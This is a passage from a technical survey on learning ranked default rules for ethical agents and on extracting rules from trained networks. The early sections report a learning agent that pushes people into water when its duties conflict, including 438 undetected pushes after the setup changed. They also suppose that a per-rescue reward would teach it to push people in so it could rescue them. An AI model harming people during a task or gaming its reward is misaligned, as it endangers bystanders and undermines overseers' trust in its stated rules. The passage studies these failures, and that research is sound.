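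In the five tests below, each with 1,000 episodes, the agent always delivered its package. In the two tests that start with a conflict, a collision pushes the other person into the water half the time.

| Test | Episodes with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed | Episodes with a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bridge | 631 | 631 | 44 | 44 |
| Larger map, three bridges | 577 | 568 | 40 | 40 |
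| Conflict at the start, 10% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 | 1,000 |
| Conflict at the start, 30% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 413 | 450 | 1,000 |
| Person blocking a different bridge than in training | | | 438 | 0 |

In the first two tests, the number of people pushed equals the number of conflicts, which fits the ranking the agent had learned. But on the original bridge these pushes were unnecessary. Swimmers survived for 15 steps, so the agent could have waited one step for the bridge to clear and still arrived in time. Another agent, which Dargasz trained to maximize a combined reward for deliveries, rescues and not pushing, did wait. It pushed nobody, and it rescued someone in all 874 episodes in which somebody fell in.

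Dargasz replies that this agent had adapted to details that wouldn't carry over to the real world. It had learned how long swimmers survive, and it even waited at the spot where one person always fell in. The judge was assumed not to know the survival time, so Dargasz considers it reasonable to put rescue first. Her point about training in a single environment is fair, but she didn't compare the two kinds of agent in an environment with random drowning times. The method she used to set the other agent's rewards couldn't handle randomness, and it exceeded a two-hour limit on the larger map.

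The conflict also depends on how we word the duty. The agent has to rescue people "as quickly as possible", so even one step of waiting counts as a violation. Dargasz suggests adding a separate duty to rescue people before they drown. This duty would rank above not pushing, which would rank above rescuing as quickly as possible. The agent could then wait when there is time. Corrections that only reorder the original two duties can't produce this solution.

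The last row of the table matters most for anyone who wants to check such an agent by reading its rules. Dargasz trained the agent with a person permanently blocking one bridge, then moved the person to the other bridge. The agent pushed people 438 times and detected no conflict. The fault was in the network that detects risky steps, not in the rules, because that network's training had never included anyone on the second bridge. Retraining it stopped the pushing, but the agent then completed only 586 deliveries, because its delivery network, which also needed retraining, kept directing it to the blocked bridge.

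Rewards can cause a similar gap between rules and behavior. Dargasz rewarded the rescue network only when nobody was left in the water. She points out that a reward for each rescue would probably have taught it to push people in so it could rescue them. The rule in the theory would still have been "rescue people who are in the water".

The judge in all these experiments was a program with the two rules and their ranking written into it. The results therefore show that the agent can copy two rules and one priority from a judge that applies them consistently, but not how well it would learn from people.

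Even this judge sometimes corrected an agent whose reasoning was right. The judge expected the agent to stay off a bridge whenever someone was on it, but the agent had learned only to avoid the step that would push them. The agent ignores corrections about a duty it is already acting on, since its theory needs no change. But this also means the corrections can't improve how it carries out the duty. Dargasz suggests learning the rewards from human feedback too.

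### When corrections undo each other

Dargasz writes that after a correction, the agent's reasoning is guaranteed to match that correction in all future situations with the same morally relevant facts. The update rule doesn't ensure this, because it ranks the corrected duty above everything the agent was acting on, including duties unrelated to the mistake.

Suppose the judge also wants the agent to pick up litter, but cares more that it doesn't push people. So far, the agent knows only the rule against pushing.

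1. Someone is on the bridge, and there is litter on the shore. The agent obeys the rule against pushing but walks past the litter. The judge says it should have picked it up. The agent could have done both, but it now ranks litter above not pushing.
2. Next time, the litter lies on the bridge behind a person. The two duties conflict, and the agent pushes the person to get to the litter. The judge objects, so the agent ranks not pushing above litter.
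3. The same situation occurs again. Each duty now outranks the other.

Under the definitions Dargasz adopts from Horty, each rule defeats the other, and the only proper scenario is the empty set. The agent therefore recognizes no duty in this situation and goes back to delivering its package with no filter against pushing. Further corrections can't help, because the agent wasn't acting on any default, so the corrected rule has nothing to outrank.

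The judge in this example was consistent, so the update rule caused the cycle. Dargasz's experiments had little chance of revealing the problem because they used only two duties. If the agent learned about rescue while obeying the rule against pushing, the unnecessary ranking happened to be the one the judge wanted.

The agent already computes which duties conflict, so it could avoid this failure by ranking the corrected duty only above those that conflict with it in the current situation. The first correction about litter would then add a rule but no priority. When the duties later conflict, the judge's correction would give priority to not pushing. If the agent can satisfy any two of three duties but not all three, a correction would still be ambiguous, because it doesn't identify which of the other two the agent should violate.

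Opposite corrections can also come from a judge who notices something the agent's facts leave out. Suppose the judge wants the agent to rush when a swimmer is struggling and wait when the swimmer is floating calmly. If the agent records only that someone is in the water and someone is on the bridge, the two situations look identical, and the corrections again produce a cycle.

The agent can handle this if "the swimmer is struggling" is one of its facts and the judge gives it as the reason for rushing. It then learns a separate rule for struggling swimmers that outranks the rule against pushing, which in turn outranks the general rescue rule. If the judge gives only the less specific reason that someone is in the water, the cycle returns, so the judge must name the right reason as well as the right duty. Each correction contains only one fact, so the judge can't cite a combination of facts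 unless somebody has already defined it as a single fact.

Dargasz doesn't discuss cycles or the ranking of compatible duties. As future work, she proposes letting priorities depend on the situation, which Horty's theory allows through rules whose conclusion is itself a priority. In her example, not pushing takes priority if some safe action still leaves a good enough expected outcome for the rescue, and otherwise rescue takes priority. This would let the agent treat the two swimmers differently and show the reason in its theory.

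Someone would have to decide what counts as good enough, which Dargasz calls an "ethical hyper-parameter". She thinks the judge should determine it through feedback, rather than the programmer. But the judge's corrections currently name a duty and a fact, so teaching such a rule would require another kind of correction. The proposal also wouldn't fix a ranking the agent had wrongly inferred between compatible duties.

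### Requiring each ruling to fit the earlier ones

The agent accepts any correction before checking whether it is consistent with the others. In 2022 Canavotto and Horty proposed acquiring norms piecemeal from decisions, using the reason model of precedent. *Towards a generalized Reason Model* (Thölke, 2024) describes their two examples: a robot that looks after children and a program that chooses between candidates for a donated organ. Such a system would treat as precedents the decisions it observes people making or extracts from documents.

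Under the reason model, a new ruling must be consistent with the earlier ones. Suppose somebody first rules that the agent should rush to a swimmer even though a person is on the bridge. To rule in a later case that it should wait, they have to distinguish that case from the first, for example by pointing out that the new swimmer is calm. The new ruling can then rest on the combination of a person on the bridge and a calm swimmer, which doesn't contradict the first ruling.

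This requirement makes the person look for a missing fact when they are most likely to remember it. The reason model also compares groups of factors, which Dargasz's agent can't do. Because the model ranks only opposing factors, a ruling about litter on the shore implies nothing about pushing people, unless somebody counts the person on the bridge as a reason against picking up that litter.

The drawback is that if the first ruling was wrong, a later teacher can narrow it by finding differences between cases but can't reverse it. People often correct a program because they have changed their minds, so it would make sense for the program to show them the old ruling with an option to withdraw it.

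Consistency is also hard to maintain when several people teach the same program. Thölke points out that a child-care robot that learns from several families' decisions would almost certainly have conflicting precedents. Canavotto's rule for inconsistent precedents would still give the robot at least one permissible ruling, whereas Dargasz's agent can end up with no duty when its precedents conflict.

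Thölke wants to adapt the reason model for use outside law. Handwritten norms are easy to inspect but slow to write, while norms learned by neural networks are quicker to acquire but hard to understand. Individual decisions might avoid both problems, since each one is simple enough to record automatically and people can check it. A general model would need more than the original offers:

- descriptions that capture more than whether a factor is present
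- a way of applying precedents that goes beyond identical cases without letting unrelated ones interfere
- results that distinguish a narrow win from a clear one
- a method for dealing with conflicting precedents

Thölke combines features of existing models to meet these requirements and calls the result a step toward a general framework. The third requirement would matter on the bridge. If the program classifies both waiting and rushing as wrong, the agent still has to do one or the other, and a model that only labels actions right or wrong gives it no basis for choosing.

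## Which examples suffice to identify a rule or a priority

Every learner described so far returns a theory that fits all or most of its examples, but other theories may fit them equally well. More examples can rule some of these out. Whether only the right theory eventually remains depends on which theories the learner may consider and how it receives the examples.

### Learning in the limit

E. Mark Gold introduced identification in the limit in the 1960s to study how languages can be learned. A learner receives an endless stream of examples that eventually includes every possible one, and it proposes a theory after each example. It identifies the target in the limit if it changes its theory only finitely many times and ends with a correct one. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached its final theory.

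There may be no one who knows whether a set of examples is enough to identify a default rule. "Withhold if confided" fits cases a to d of the nine secrets but does not fit case f. A thousand more cases like a would have made the rule look safer, but it would still have failed on case f.

If the learner sees only positive examples, it may never converge. Suppose it sees only secrets that somebody was right to keep. The true rule is either "always keep a confidence" or "keep it unless more than *n* people are in danger", for some *n*. One learner might set the limit at the largest number of people in danger it has seen so far. That works for every *n*, but if the true rule has no exception, larger numbers keep turning up and the learner keeps raising its limit forever. Another learner might assume there is no exception. If there is one, every rightly kept secret still fits this learner's rule,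 so it never discovers the mistake. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every rule in a family like this one.

Negative examples solve the problem. The learner can assume there is no exception until it sees a secret that somebody should have disclosed, and from then on use the largest number at which keeping the secret was right. More generally, a learner with both kinds of examples can list all possible theories in a fixed order and always propose the first one that fits. If the labels contain no mistakes and the correct theory is in the list, some example will eventually contradict each wrong theory ahead of it. This works for exceptions nested to any finite depth. Dimopoulos and Kakas gave the same kind of guarantee for their early learner of exceptions.

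Restricting the theories can help too. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that positive examples are enough if only finitely many of the possible theories cover each case. The rules about secrets would meet this condition if *n* could not exceed ten.

### How many random cases are enough

Unlike convergence in the limit, Leslie Valiant's 1984 model of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning lets us calculate how many examples to collect. It requires less of the learner. The cases come independently from a fixed source, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must find a theory that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases from that source.

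If there are finitely many possible theories, the calculation is short. A theory that is wrong in more than ε of cases has a chance of at most (1 − ε)ᵐ of fitting *m* random cases, which is less than e^(−εm). With *H* possible theories, the chance that any such bad theory fits is therefore less than *H* times e^(−εm). This is at most δ if:

```
m ≥ ( ln H + ln(1/δ) ) / ε
```

Any learner that returns a theory fitting all *m* cases then meets the standard. The result holds if the correct theory is among the *H* possibilities and every label is correct.

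Suppose we want to learn a strict ranking of ten defaults. There are 45 pairs of defaults and 10!, or 3,628,800, possible rankings. For an error of 5% with 95% confidence, the formula gives (15.1 + 3.0) / 0.05, or about 362 cases. We can need far fewer if somebody chooses the cases:

| Who chooses the comparisons | Number needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| someone who already knows the ranking | 9 | exact ranking |
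| someone who doesn't know it | at least 22 | exact ranking |
| chance, with all 45 pairs equally likely | about 230 | exact ranking, with 95% probability |
| chance, with any mixture of cases | about 362 | at most 5% error, with 95% probability |

A teacher who knows the ranking of ten defaults can convey it with nine comparisons, each between a default and the next one down. The other 36 comparisons follow from these. A learner who doesn't know the ranking gets at most one yes-or-no answer per question. There are about 3.6 million possible rankings and 21 answers can distinguish only about 2.1 million, so at least 22 questions are necessary, and an efficient sorting method needs no more than that. Randomly chosen comparisons identify the ranking only once they include all nine neighboring pairs, because only a direct comparison shows which of two neighbors ranks higher. These counts assume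 that the person answering never contradicts the ranking.

### Conflicts that rarely come up

Random sampling is an especially inefficient way to learn about rare conflicts. If two defaults conflict in one case out of 1,000, the probability that 1,000 random cases contain no conflict is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A 95% chance of seeing at least one conflict requires almost 3,000 cases.

A theory that always resolves this conflict wrongly can still satisfy the PAC criterion, because it makes mistakes in only 0.1% of cases and the allowance is 5%. We could reduce the allowance to just under 0.1%, but the formula would then require more than 18,000 cases to rank the ten defaults. If the conflict is between keeping a confidence and protecting somebody's life, it makes more sense to ask about it directly.

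Gold proved that letting a learner ask about particular cases doesn't let it identify anything more in the limit, since it can always wait for those cases to turn up. But a program that is already making decisions may make harmful ones while it waits.

To find a useful question, the program can take two theories that fit all its examples and look for a case where their conclusions differ. For instance, the five-rule theory that ABA Learning can find for the nine secrets and the nested theory give different conclusions about a secret that is handled but neither confided nor dangerous. The answer to a question about such a secret would rule out one of the two theories.

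This method only finds conflicts that the recorded features can describe, and people may judge an invented case differently from a real one. The chosen cases also provide little evidence of how often the theory will be wrong in practice, so researchers would still need a separate random sample to measure that.

### Ranked defaults as decision lists

A decision list is a series of rules in which the first one that applies decides the case, so it represents ranked defaults directly. In *Learning Decision Lists*, Rivest (1987) proved that such lists are efficiently learnable in Valiant's sense if each rule has at most *k* conditions, for a fixed *k*. His algorithm finds a list that fits the examples whenever one exists.

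The learner looks for any condition that picks out remaining examples with only one label, makes it the next rule and removes those examples. On the nine secrets, with one condition per rule, this can give:

```
if not confided:  do not withhold
else if handled:  withhold
else if danger:   do not withhold
else:             withhold
```

This agrees with the nested theory on all eight combinations of features. The procedure is greedy, like FOLD, but it always finds a list that fits all the examples if one exists. Such a list also fits the examples that remain after each step, so its first rule that applies to any of them can always be added next.

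As with FOLD-RM, the order of the rules is weak evidence of what people consider important. With "if there is no danger, withhold" as its second rule, the learner could have produced an equally long list in which danger is never a reason for disclosure.

Rivest also showed that these lists can express everything that several other common representations can, including decision trees of depth *k*. Kohavi and Benson (1993), in *Research Note on Decision Lists*, found a false claim in his proof of one of these results but proved a stronger theorem that restores the result.

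A class of rule lists can be efficiently learnable and still require a large data set. With 20 yes-or-no features, the finite-class formula gives about 3,100 examples for lists with one condition per rule and about 109,000 for lists with up to two, at the same 5% error and 95% confidence. These are upper limits, and most of the lists they allow for are very long. If we knew that four rules and a final default were enough, about 660 examples would be sufficient even with up to two conditions per rule, but a simple search would have to go through about 13 trillion lists. *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* looks for fast algorithms for which the number of examples required grows with the size of the theory rather than with the number of recorded features.

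Lexicographic preferences, which compare two options by the most important consideration on which they differ, can be learned the same way. The learner puts first any consideration that never favors the option the person rejected, removes the comparisons it decides, and repeats. For ten considerations, the formula gives about 362 comparisons if we know which direction the person prefers on each, and about 500 if we don't. This assumes the person ranks the considerations strictly instead of weighing them. The procedure returns only one ranking, even when several fit, as with the wild-animal cases.

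### Exceptions to exceptions as nested differences

In *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (1990), Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth studied theories of the form "A, except B, except C". Each letter stands for a set of cases, and the sets come from a class that also contains the overlap of any two of its sets. Sets defined by a list of required features form such a class. For example, the overlap of the confided cases and the dangerous cases is the set of cases with both features.

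We can learn such a theory by repeatedly taking the smallest set that covers the examples in question. On the nine secrets, using only features that are present:

1. The positive cases a to e have only `confided` in common, so the first set is all confided cases. It wrongly includes f and g.
2. Cases f and g share `confided` and `danger`, so the second set is all confided cases with a danger. It wrongly includes e.
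3. Case e has all three features, so the third set is all cases with all three. It includes no mistakes.

The result, "withhold confided secrets, except those with a danger, except those that somebody is handling", is the nested theory that FOLD flattened. If the learner could also use the absence of a feature, it would describe f and g as "confided, danger and not handled" and stop after the second step.

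Helmbold and colleagues report that their algorithms are optimal or nearly optimal in the number of examples they need and the number of mistakes they make while learning. Auer (2000) developed a version for noisy data. The share of noise it tolerates depends on the class of sets at each level and doesn't shrink as the theory becomes more complex.

These results assume that each level is a single set from the class. Suppose a confidence has two unrelated exceptions, danger and release by the person who confided it. The cases where only one of these applies share only `confided`, so the second set would be the same as the first, and the learner would make no progress. A decision list can handle this by giving each exception its own rule.

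### Learning from defaults instead of cases

People can sometimes tell us their defaults directly, such as "if someone confides a secret, you typically keep it". Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert (2016), in *Learning Possibilistic Logic Theories from Default Rules*, learn from statements of this kind that people accept or reject. The learned theory places formulas on levels of certainty. Here is one for the secrets:

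```
level 3:  confided and danger and handled → withhold
level 2:  confided and danger → do not withhold
level 1:  confided → withhold
```

To find out what typically follows from some facts, the program adds the facts as certain and removes whole levels from the bottom until no contradiction remains. When a confided secret involves a danger, it removes level 1 and concludes that we shouldn't withhold the secret. If somebody is handling the danger, it has to remove level 2 as well, and it concludes from level 3 that we should withhold the secret. Removing a whole level also removes any unrelated defaults on it.

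Rejected defaults can be as informative as accepted ones. Suppose alarms and alarm tests are both unusual, people leave the building when an alarm rings, and the caretaker posts a notice when there is a test. The usual way of ranking these four defaults implies that people also leave when an alarm rings during a test. If someone rejects that conclusion, a different ranking of the same formulas avoids it. Kuželka and colleagues give an abstract version of this example, which shows that accepted defaults alone may not determine the ranking.

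They also bound how many examples such a ranking requires, using the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the possible theories can label in every possible way. A larger dimension generally means a learner needs more data. For *n* fixed formulas on at most *k* levels, the dimension is at most *n* log₂ *k*. For some sets of formulas it is at least a quarter of *n* (log₂ *k* − 1), so the upper bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor. If the learner instead chooses *m* of the *n* formulas, the dimension is at most *m* (log₂ *n* + log₂ *k*).

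For example, putting 1,000 formulas on three levels gives an upper bound of about 1,585, while choosing only ten of them gives about 116. So short theories with few levels are easier to learn and to read. When two theories make equally many mistakes on the training data, Kuželka and colleagues recommend the one with fewer levels. Their analysis assumes that the examples come independently from a fixed source, but allows them to contain mistakes.

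Finding the best levels can be very slow, so their program uses a greedy search. They tested it on choices that crowdworkers made in 3,706 American football situations and 2,388 poker situations, each judged by five people. The test set contained only judgments by people who hadn't contributed to the training set.

| | Possibilistic theory | Decision tree | Random forest | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
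| Poker | 40.5% | 41.1% | 38.6% | 39.9% |
| Football | 68.3% | 74.6% | 72.4% | 73.1% |

The poker theory was less than a tenth the size of the decision tree. Its most general rule is to call. A more specific rule is to raise with three of a kind, except when the board shows three hearts and the opponent has just raised. Using a readable theory of human judgments like this one reduces accuracy only slightly in poker, but by about six points in football. Disagreement among the players may partly explain why all four methods scored low in poker.

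In *On the Learnability of Possibilistic Theories*, Persia and Ozaki (2020) ask when a learner can recover a possibilistic theory exactly by questioning a teacher who always answers correctly. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a statement follows from the teacher's theory with at least a given certainty. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole theory, and the teacher either accepts it or gives a counterexample.

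Membership queries alone are not enough, except in trivial cases, because the learner can't tell when to stop. If a formula has certainty of at least 0.1, its exact certainty might be 0.1, 0.11 or 0.111. Fixing the number of decimal places removes this obstacle if the formulas without certainties are learnable from membership queries. Equivalence queries alone are enough in principle, since the learner can propose every theory in turn, but this could take an extremely long time. Persia and Ozaki prove that many classes of theories that are learnable in polynomial time with both kinds of query remain so when levels of certainty are added. One such class is propositional Horn theories, whose rules have only positive conditions.

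Few people could answer an equivalence query, because they would have to compare an entire theory with everything they believe. Replacing these queries with random cases turns exact learning into PAC learning with membership queries. Machine coaching uses a similar substitute when the coach waits for a wrong decision before objecting. With either substitute, a rare conflict can go unnoticed unless the learner asks about it.

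### When a feature is hidden

So far we have assumed that every case records all the relevant features. In practice, a missing entry about danger may mean that there was no danger or that nobody wrote it down. Loizos Michael proposed a model in which each feature is true, false or hidden. A masking process hides some of the values, and which ones it hides may depend on the case. For example, people who put others at risk have a reason to keep the danger out of the record.

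Negation as failure treats an unrecorded feature as false. Suppose 200 of 1,000 confided secrets involve an unhandled danger, but the records mention the danger in only 100 of those. The rule "withhold if confided and not danger" then withholds 900 secrets, 100 of them wrongly. More cases of the same kind won't reduce this share. A learner gets 900 identical records with conflicting labels and might treat the 100 dangerous ones as noise.

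Recording "unknown" separately would help. If the records confirmed that 600 of the 900 secrets were harmless, the program could withhold those and ask somebody about the other 300, of which 100 involve danger. Anyone reading a learned rule that contains "not danger" therefore needs to know whether it means "no danger" or "no danger on record".

In *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, Juba (2012) uses Michael's model and calls a formula *witnessed* if the visible values settle whether it is true. "Danger or handled" is witnessed to be true if the record shows that somebody is handling the matter, even if the value for danger is hidden. "Not danger" is witnessed only if the record gives a value for danger. This prevents a program from counting missing information as evidence.

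### Answering questions without writing a theory

Juba's method is called implicit learning, because it answers questions from examples and background knowledge without producing a theory. To test whether a statement is true in nearly all cases, it does the following:

1. For each example, it inserts the visible values into the background knowledge and the statement.
2. It tries to prove what remains of the statement with a limited but fast proof method.
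3. It accepts the statement if the share of examples without a proof is at most the error allowance ε.

Juba illustrates the idea with an aviary. We know that its birds fly unless they are penguins, and that penguins eat fish. At feeding time, we notice that most of the birds don't eat fish. Those birds can't be penguins, so they fly. We can conclude that most of the birds fly without having seen any of them fly. If we couldn't observe a bird's diet, the proof that it flies counts as failed, so hidden information makes the method more cautious.

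The number of examples it needs is:

```
m = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²)
```

Here γ is a margin on either side of the error allowance. With a margin of 5% and 95% confidence, about 600 examples are enough, no matter how many features there are. If the error allowance is 10%, the program should accept a statement that it can prove from the background knowledge and formulas witnessed to be true in at least 95% of cases. It should reject a statement that holds in fewer than 85% of cases, where any case that violates the background knowledge counts as one in which the statement holds. There is no guarantee for statements that meet neither condition. The theorem allows any masking process, but requires independent examples and a proof method that still works after the program inserts the visible values.

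The proof can rely on formulas that aren't true in every case, but small errors can add up when a program combines several rules. If ten rules are each right in 99% of cases, a conclusion that depends on all of them is guaranteed to be right in only 90% of cases.

*Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic* (Belle and Juba, 2019) extends the method to general rules about infinitely many individuals. *Polynomial-time probabilistic reasoning with partial observations via implicit learning in probability logics* (Juba, 2018) extends it to questions about probabilities, again without assuming that values are hidden at random.

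For our purposes, the drawback of implicit learning is that it produces no theory a person can read. A person can check the background knowledge and the proof for a particular example, but can't correct a mistaken exception, because the program never outputs its exceptions. Implicit learning could still help test a theory learned by another method, by checking each rule against incomplete records.

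### What examples can tell apart in answer set programs

Some theories remain indistinguishable even with unlimited examples. In *The Complexity and Generality of Learning Answer Set Programs*, Law, Russo and Broda (2018) analyze which programs each kind of learning can tell apart. Brave learning, which requires only that one answer set fit all the examples, can never learn a hard constraint. A constraint only removes answer sets, so any answer set that fits the examples with the constraint is also present without it.

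Brave learning can fail when the examples we need belong to different answer sets. Suppose the correct program allows a coin to land heads or tails. We need an example of tails to rule out "always heads" and an example of heads to rule out "always tails", but brave learning requires a single answer set that contains both, and the coin can't land both ways at once. ILASP avoids this by letting different answer sets fit different examples. *Turning 30* (2020), a survey of inductive logic programming, notes that some programs can't be learned without both brave and cautious requirements. With contexts and ordering examples, ILASP can separate any two programs unless they behave the same way and rank their answer sets the same way whatever facts or rules we add to both.

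Law and colleagues also compare how hard the learning problems are in the worst case:

| Kind of learning | Checking whether a given theory fits | Deciding whether any theory fits |
|---|---|---|
| Brave | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Cautious | DP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| ILASP, including orderings, contexts and noise | DP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |

A problem is in NP if we can quickly check a proposed solution, although finding one may take a long time. A DP problem combines such a search with a proof that another search has no solution. Checking a theory in ILASP involves both, because some answer set must fit each positive example and none may fit a negative one. A Σ₂ᴾ problem requires finding a theory and showing that no counterexample to it exists, which researchers believe is harder still. Kuželka and colleagues' problem of finding levels that classify every default correctly is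 also Σ₂ᴾ-complete.

By this measure, learning preferences and handling noise are no harder for ILASP than cautious learning. These results describe the worst case, and ILASP solves many smaller tasks in seconds. But the results make it unlikely that any algorithm will be both fast and exact on every task, so a learner for large problems has to either restrict its theories, as decision lists do, or risk missing the best one.

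## Extracting default rules and preferences from trained neural networks

Neural networks can predict many human judgments well, but nobody can tell from their weights which considerations matter or which outweigh others. Researchers therefore try to describe trained networks with default rules or ranked preferences. They mostly use the learning methods already described, but the labels can come from the network instead of from people, and a network can label any number of invented cases with little computation.

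Some extraction methods treat the network as a black box and learn a theory from its inputs and outputs. Others use the activity of the network's internal units as conditions in rules. Black-box methods work with any model, but a theory that only describes a network's outputs is weak evidence of how the network computes them.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which an extracted theory gives the same answer as the model it describes, while accuracy is the share on which an answer matches the correct label. Suppose a network is right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and the extracted theory agrees with it in 90%. The theory's accuracy can then range from 70%, if every disagreement adds a mistake, to 90%, if every disagreement corrects one. Someone who wants to find the network's faults needs high fidelity, because a theory that corrects those faults would hide them.

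### An early method with a guarantee

In 2001, Artur d'Avila Garcez, Krysia Broda and Dov Gabbay published a method that extracts rules with negation from trained networks. They proved that the method is sound, meaning that every extracted rule is true of the network. It works best when each input can push the output in only one direction.

Here is a tiny invented network for the nine secrets. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent.

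```
score = 2 × confided + handled − danger
withhold if the score is above 1.5
```

We start with the combination most favorable to withholding, then make one feature at a time less favorable:

| Combination | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| confided, handled, no danger | 3 | withhold |
| confided, not handled, no danger | 2 | withhold |
| confided, handled, danger | 2 | withhold |
| not confided, handled, no danger | 1 | do not withhold |
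| confided, not handled, danger | 1 | do not withhold |

The three remaining combinations are all less favorable than "not confided, handled, no danger", so we don't need to test them. The two combinations with a score of 2 are the least favorable ones in which the network still withholds. Each gives a rule once we drop the features that already have their unfavorable value: "withhold if confided and no danger" and "withhold if confided and handled". These are the two flat rules that don't show the conflict between confidence and danger.

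For networks of this kind, the method is also complete, so the rules cover every case in which the network withholds. But in many networks, an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another. For these networks, Garcez, Broda and Gabbay extract rules from smaller parts of the network and combine them in a way that keeps them sound. The main obstacle is size, because each additional yes-or-no input doubles the number of input combinations. The later methods described here can handle larger models but lack this guarantee, so researchers have to measure how well the rules fit the model.

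### Feature attributions as a guide for FOLD

FOLD failed on the example of the journal that sends split decisions to a third reviewer, because neither reviewer's verdict had any gain by itself. If another model has learned the pattern, we can use that model to guide the search for rules. SHAP, a widely used explanation tool, measures how much each feature contributes to a model's prediction, averaged over every order in which we could reveal the features.

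Suppose the first reviewer approved a paper and the second did not. Before we reveal either verdict, the model predicts a 50% chance of a third review. Revealing the first verdict alone leaves the chance at 50%, but revealing it after the second raises the chance from 50% to 100%. The first verdict therefore contributes 0.25 on average, and by the same reasoning so does the second.

*Induction of Non-Monotonic Rules From Statistical Learning Models Using High-Utility Itemset Mining* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2019) presents SHAP-FOLD, an algorithm that uses these values to learn rules. It treats each example as a shopping basket in which the items are feature values and each item's profit is its SHAP value. A data-mining algorithm then finds the combination of items with the highest total profit across the positive examples. For the journal, "approved by the first and not by the second" has a profit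 of 0.5 per paper, twice that of either verdict alone, so SHAP-FOLD can choose both conditions at once. Like FOLD, it learns exceptions by swapping the positive and negative examples.

On data about cars, for example, it learned that a car is acceptable if its safety is high, unless it seats only two people or costs a lot to maintain.

Shakerin and Gupta tested SHAP-FOLD on XGBoost models, not on neural networks. On nine standard data sets, its rules were more accurate than Aleph's on five and equally accurate on four. On chess endgames, both systems were 95% accurate, but SHAP-FOLD needed three rules and eight seconds, while Aleph needed 283 rules and almost 14 minutes. The comparison doesn't include XGBoost's own accuracy or how often the rules' predictions match XGBoost's, so we don't know how much accuracy was lost in the extraction or how faithful the rules are to the model.

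*Induction of Non-monotonic Logic Programs To Explain Statistical Learning Models* (Shakerin, 2019) describes an earlier version, LIME-FOLD, which gets its attributions from LIME. LIME slightly alters a case many times, records the model's answers and fits a simple linear model to them. On the census income data, LIME-FOLD learned six rules, compared with Aleph's nearly 130, and was more accurate. But FOLD-SE later needed only two rules for the same data without consulting another model, so a short program doesn't require attributions.

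Feature-attribution methods can make the extracted rules less stable. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a review of methods for studying networks from the inside, point out that SHAP and LIME often treat features as independent when they aren't. Two models with similar accuracy can also rank the same features very differently, so the same data could yield different rules depending on which model was trained.

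### Image filters as conditions

An image consists of pixels, and rules about individual pixels would mean nothing to a reader. Convolutional networks offer something better to work with. They contain layers of filters, small pattern detectors that scan the picture, and filters in the last of these layers often respond to recognizable objects. Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, turn these filters into conditions for rules:

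1. They train the network, then record how strongly each filter in the last layer responds to each training image.
2. They set a threshold for each filter, equal to 0.6 times its average response plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. A filter counts as active in an image if its response exceeds the threshold.
3. They give the resulting table of active and inactive filters to FOLD-SE-M, a version of FOLD-SE for more than two classes. It learns an ordered list of rules with exceptions.
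4. They replace all the network's later layers with these rules.

A learned rule might state that an image belongs to class 2 if filter 54 is active, filter 3 is not, and no exception applies. Once the filters have names, it becomes:

```
target(X, bathroom) ← bathtub(X), not bed(X), not ab1(X).
```

The rules now make the predictions, so they necessarily describe the last step of the new system correctly. Fidelity here measures how closely the new system matches the original network.

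Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD on photographs of scenes and on traffic signs. Accuracy and fidelity generally fell as the number of classes grew. They attribute this to the thresholds, which discard more useful information when the filters have to represent more classes. On the hardest test, which involved ten kinds of room, even the original network was right only 70% of the time. For this test, they learned the rules from only the 10% of images in each class that the network classified most confidently.

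The NeSyFOLD paper compares its system with *ERIC* (2020), an earlier method that approximates filters in several layers with a logic program. In its best case, ERIC lost about 10% of accuracy on average, and reducing the loss required a larger program that was harder to read. NeSyFOLD was more accurate and more faithful than ERIC in every available comparison, with a much smaller set of rules.

### When the name doesn't fit the filter

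Readers can't interpret a rule about filter 54 unless they know what filter 54 detects. NeSyFOLD names filters automatically using ADE20K, a collection of images in which people have marked which object each pixel belongs to. For each filter, NeSyFOLD takes the images that produce the strongest responses and keeps only the regions the filter responds to. It then scores each kind of object by how much of these regions the object fills. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the user allows a margin of 0.1, the filter's name becomes "cabinets1 door1".

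The filter has a double name because it responds to both cabinets and doors. Sawant and Krejčí explain that a network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so one unit may respond to several unrelated things. Someone who reads "kitchen if cabinets1 door1" can't tell whether the network detected a cabinet or a door. A smaller margin would shorten the name to "cabinets1", but the filter would still respond to doors.

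A filter can also have the wrong name altogether. It is named after the images that produce its strongest responses, but much weaker responses also count as active in the rule. Suppose a filter's responses have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. The threshold is then 8.8, and if the responses follow a bell curve, the filter is active in about 62% of images. It could be named "bathtub" because of a few images and still be active in hundreds of images without a bathtub.

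The scoring is also biased toward large objects such as walls and floors, which fill a lot of any region, and filters can only be named after objects labeled in ADE20K. A filter that detects the pattern of bathroom tiles might therefore be named "wall". One could check a name such as "bathtub" by covering the bathtub in a set of photographs and seeing whether the filter stops responding.

Sometimes several filters respond to the same thing, which clutters the rules with near-duplicates. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) addresses this by grouping filters with similar responses before turning them into conditions.

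### Shorter rules through sparser networks

Changing how the network is trained can also shorten the rules. Padalkar and colleagues retrained their networks with Elite BackProp, which rewards the network for relying on a few strongly responding filters per class. They report that this made the rule sets significantly smaller without compromising accuracy or fidelity.

In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) push the filters towards clear on-or-off responses during training, so that the thresholds discard less information. Compared with earlier methods, this made the rule sets 53% smaller on average and improved accuracy by 9%. Accuracy was still about 3% below that of the original networks.

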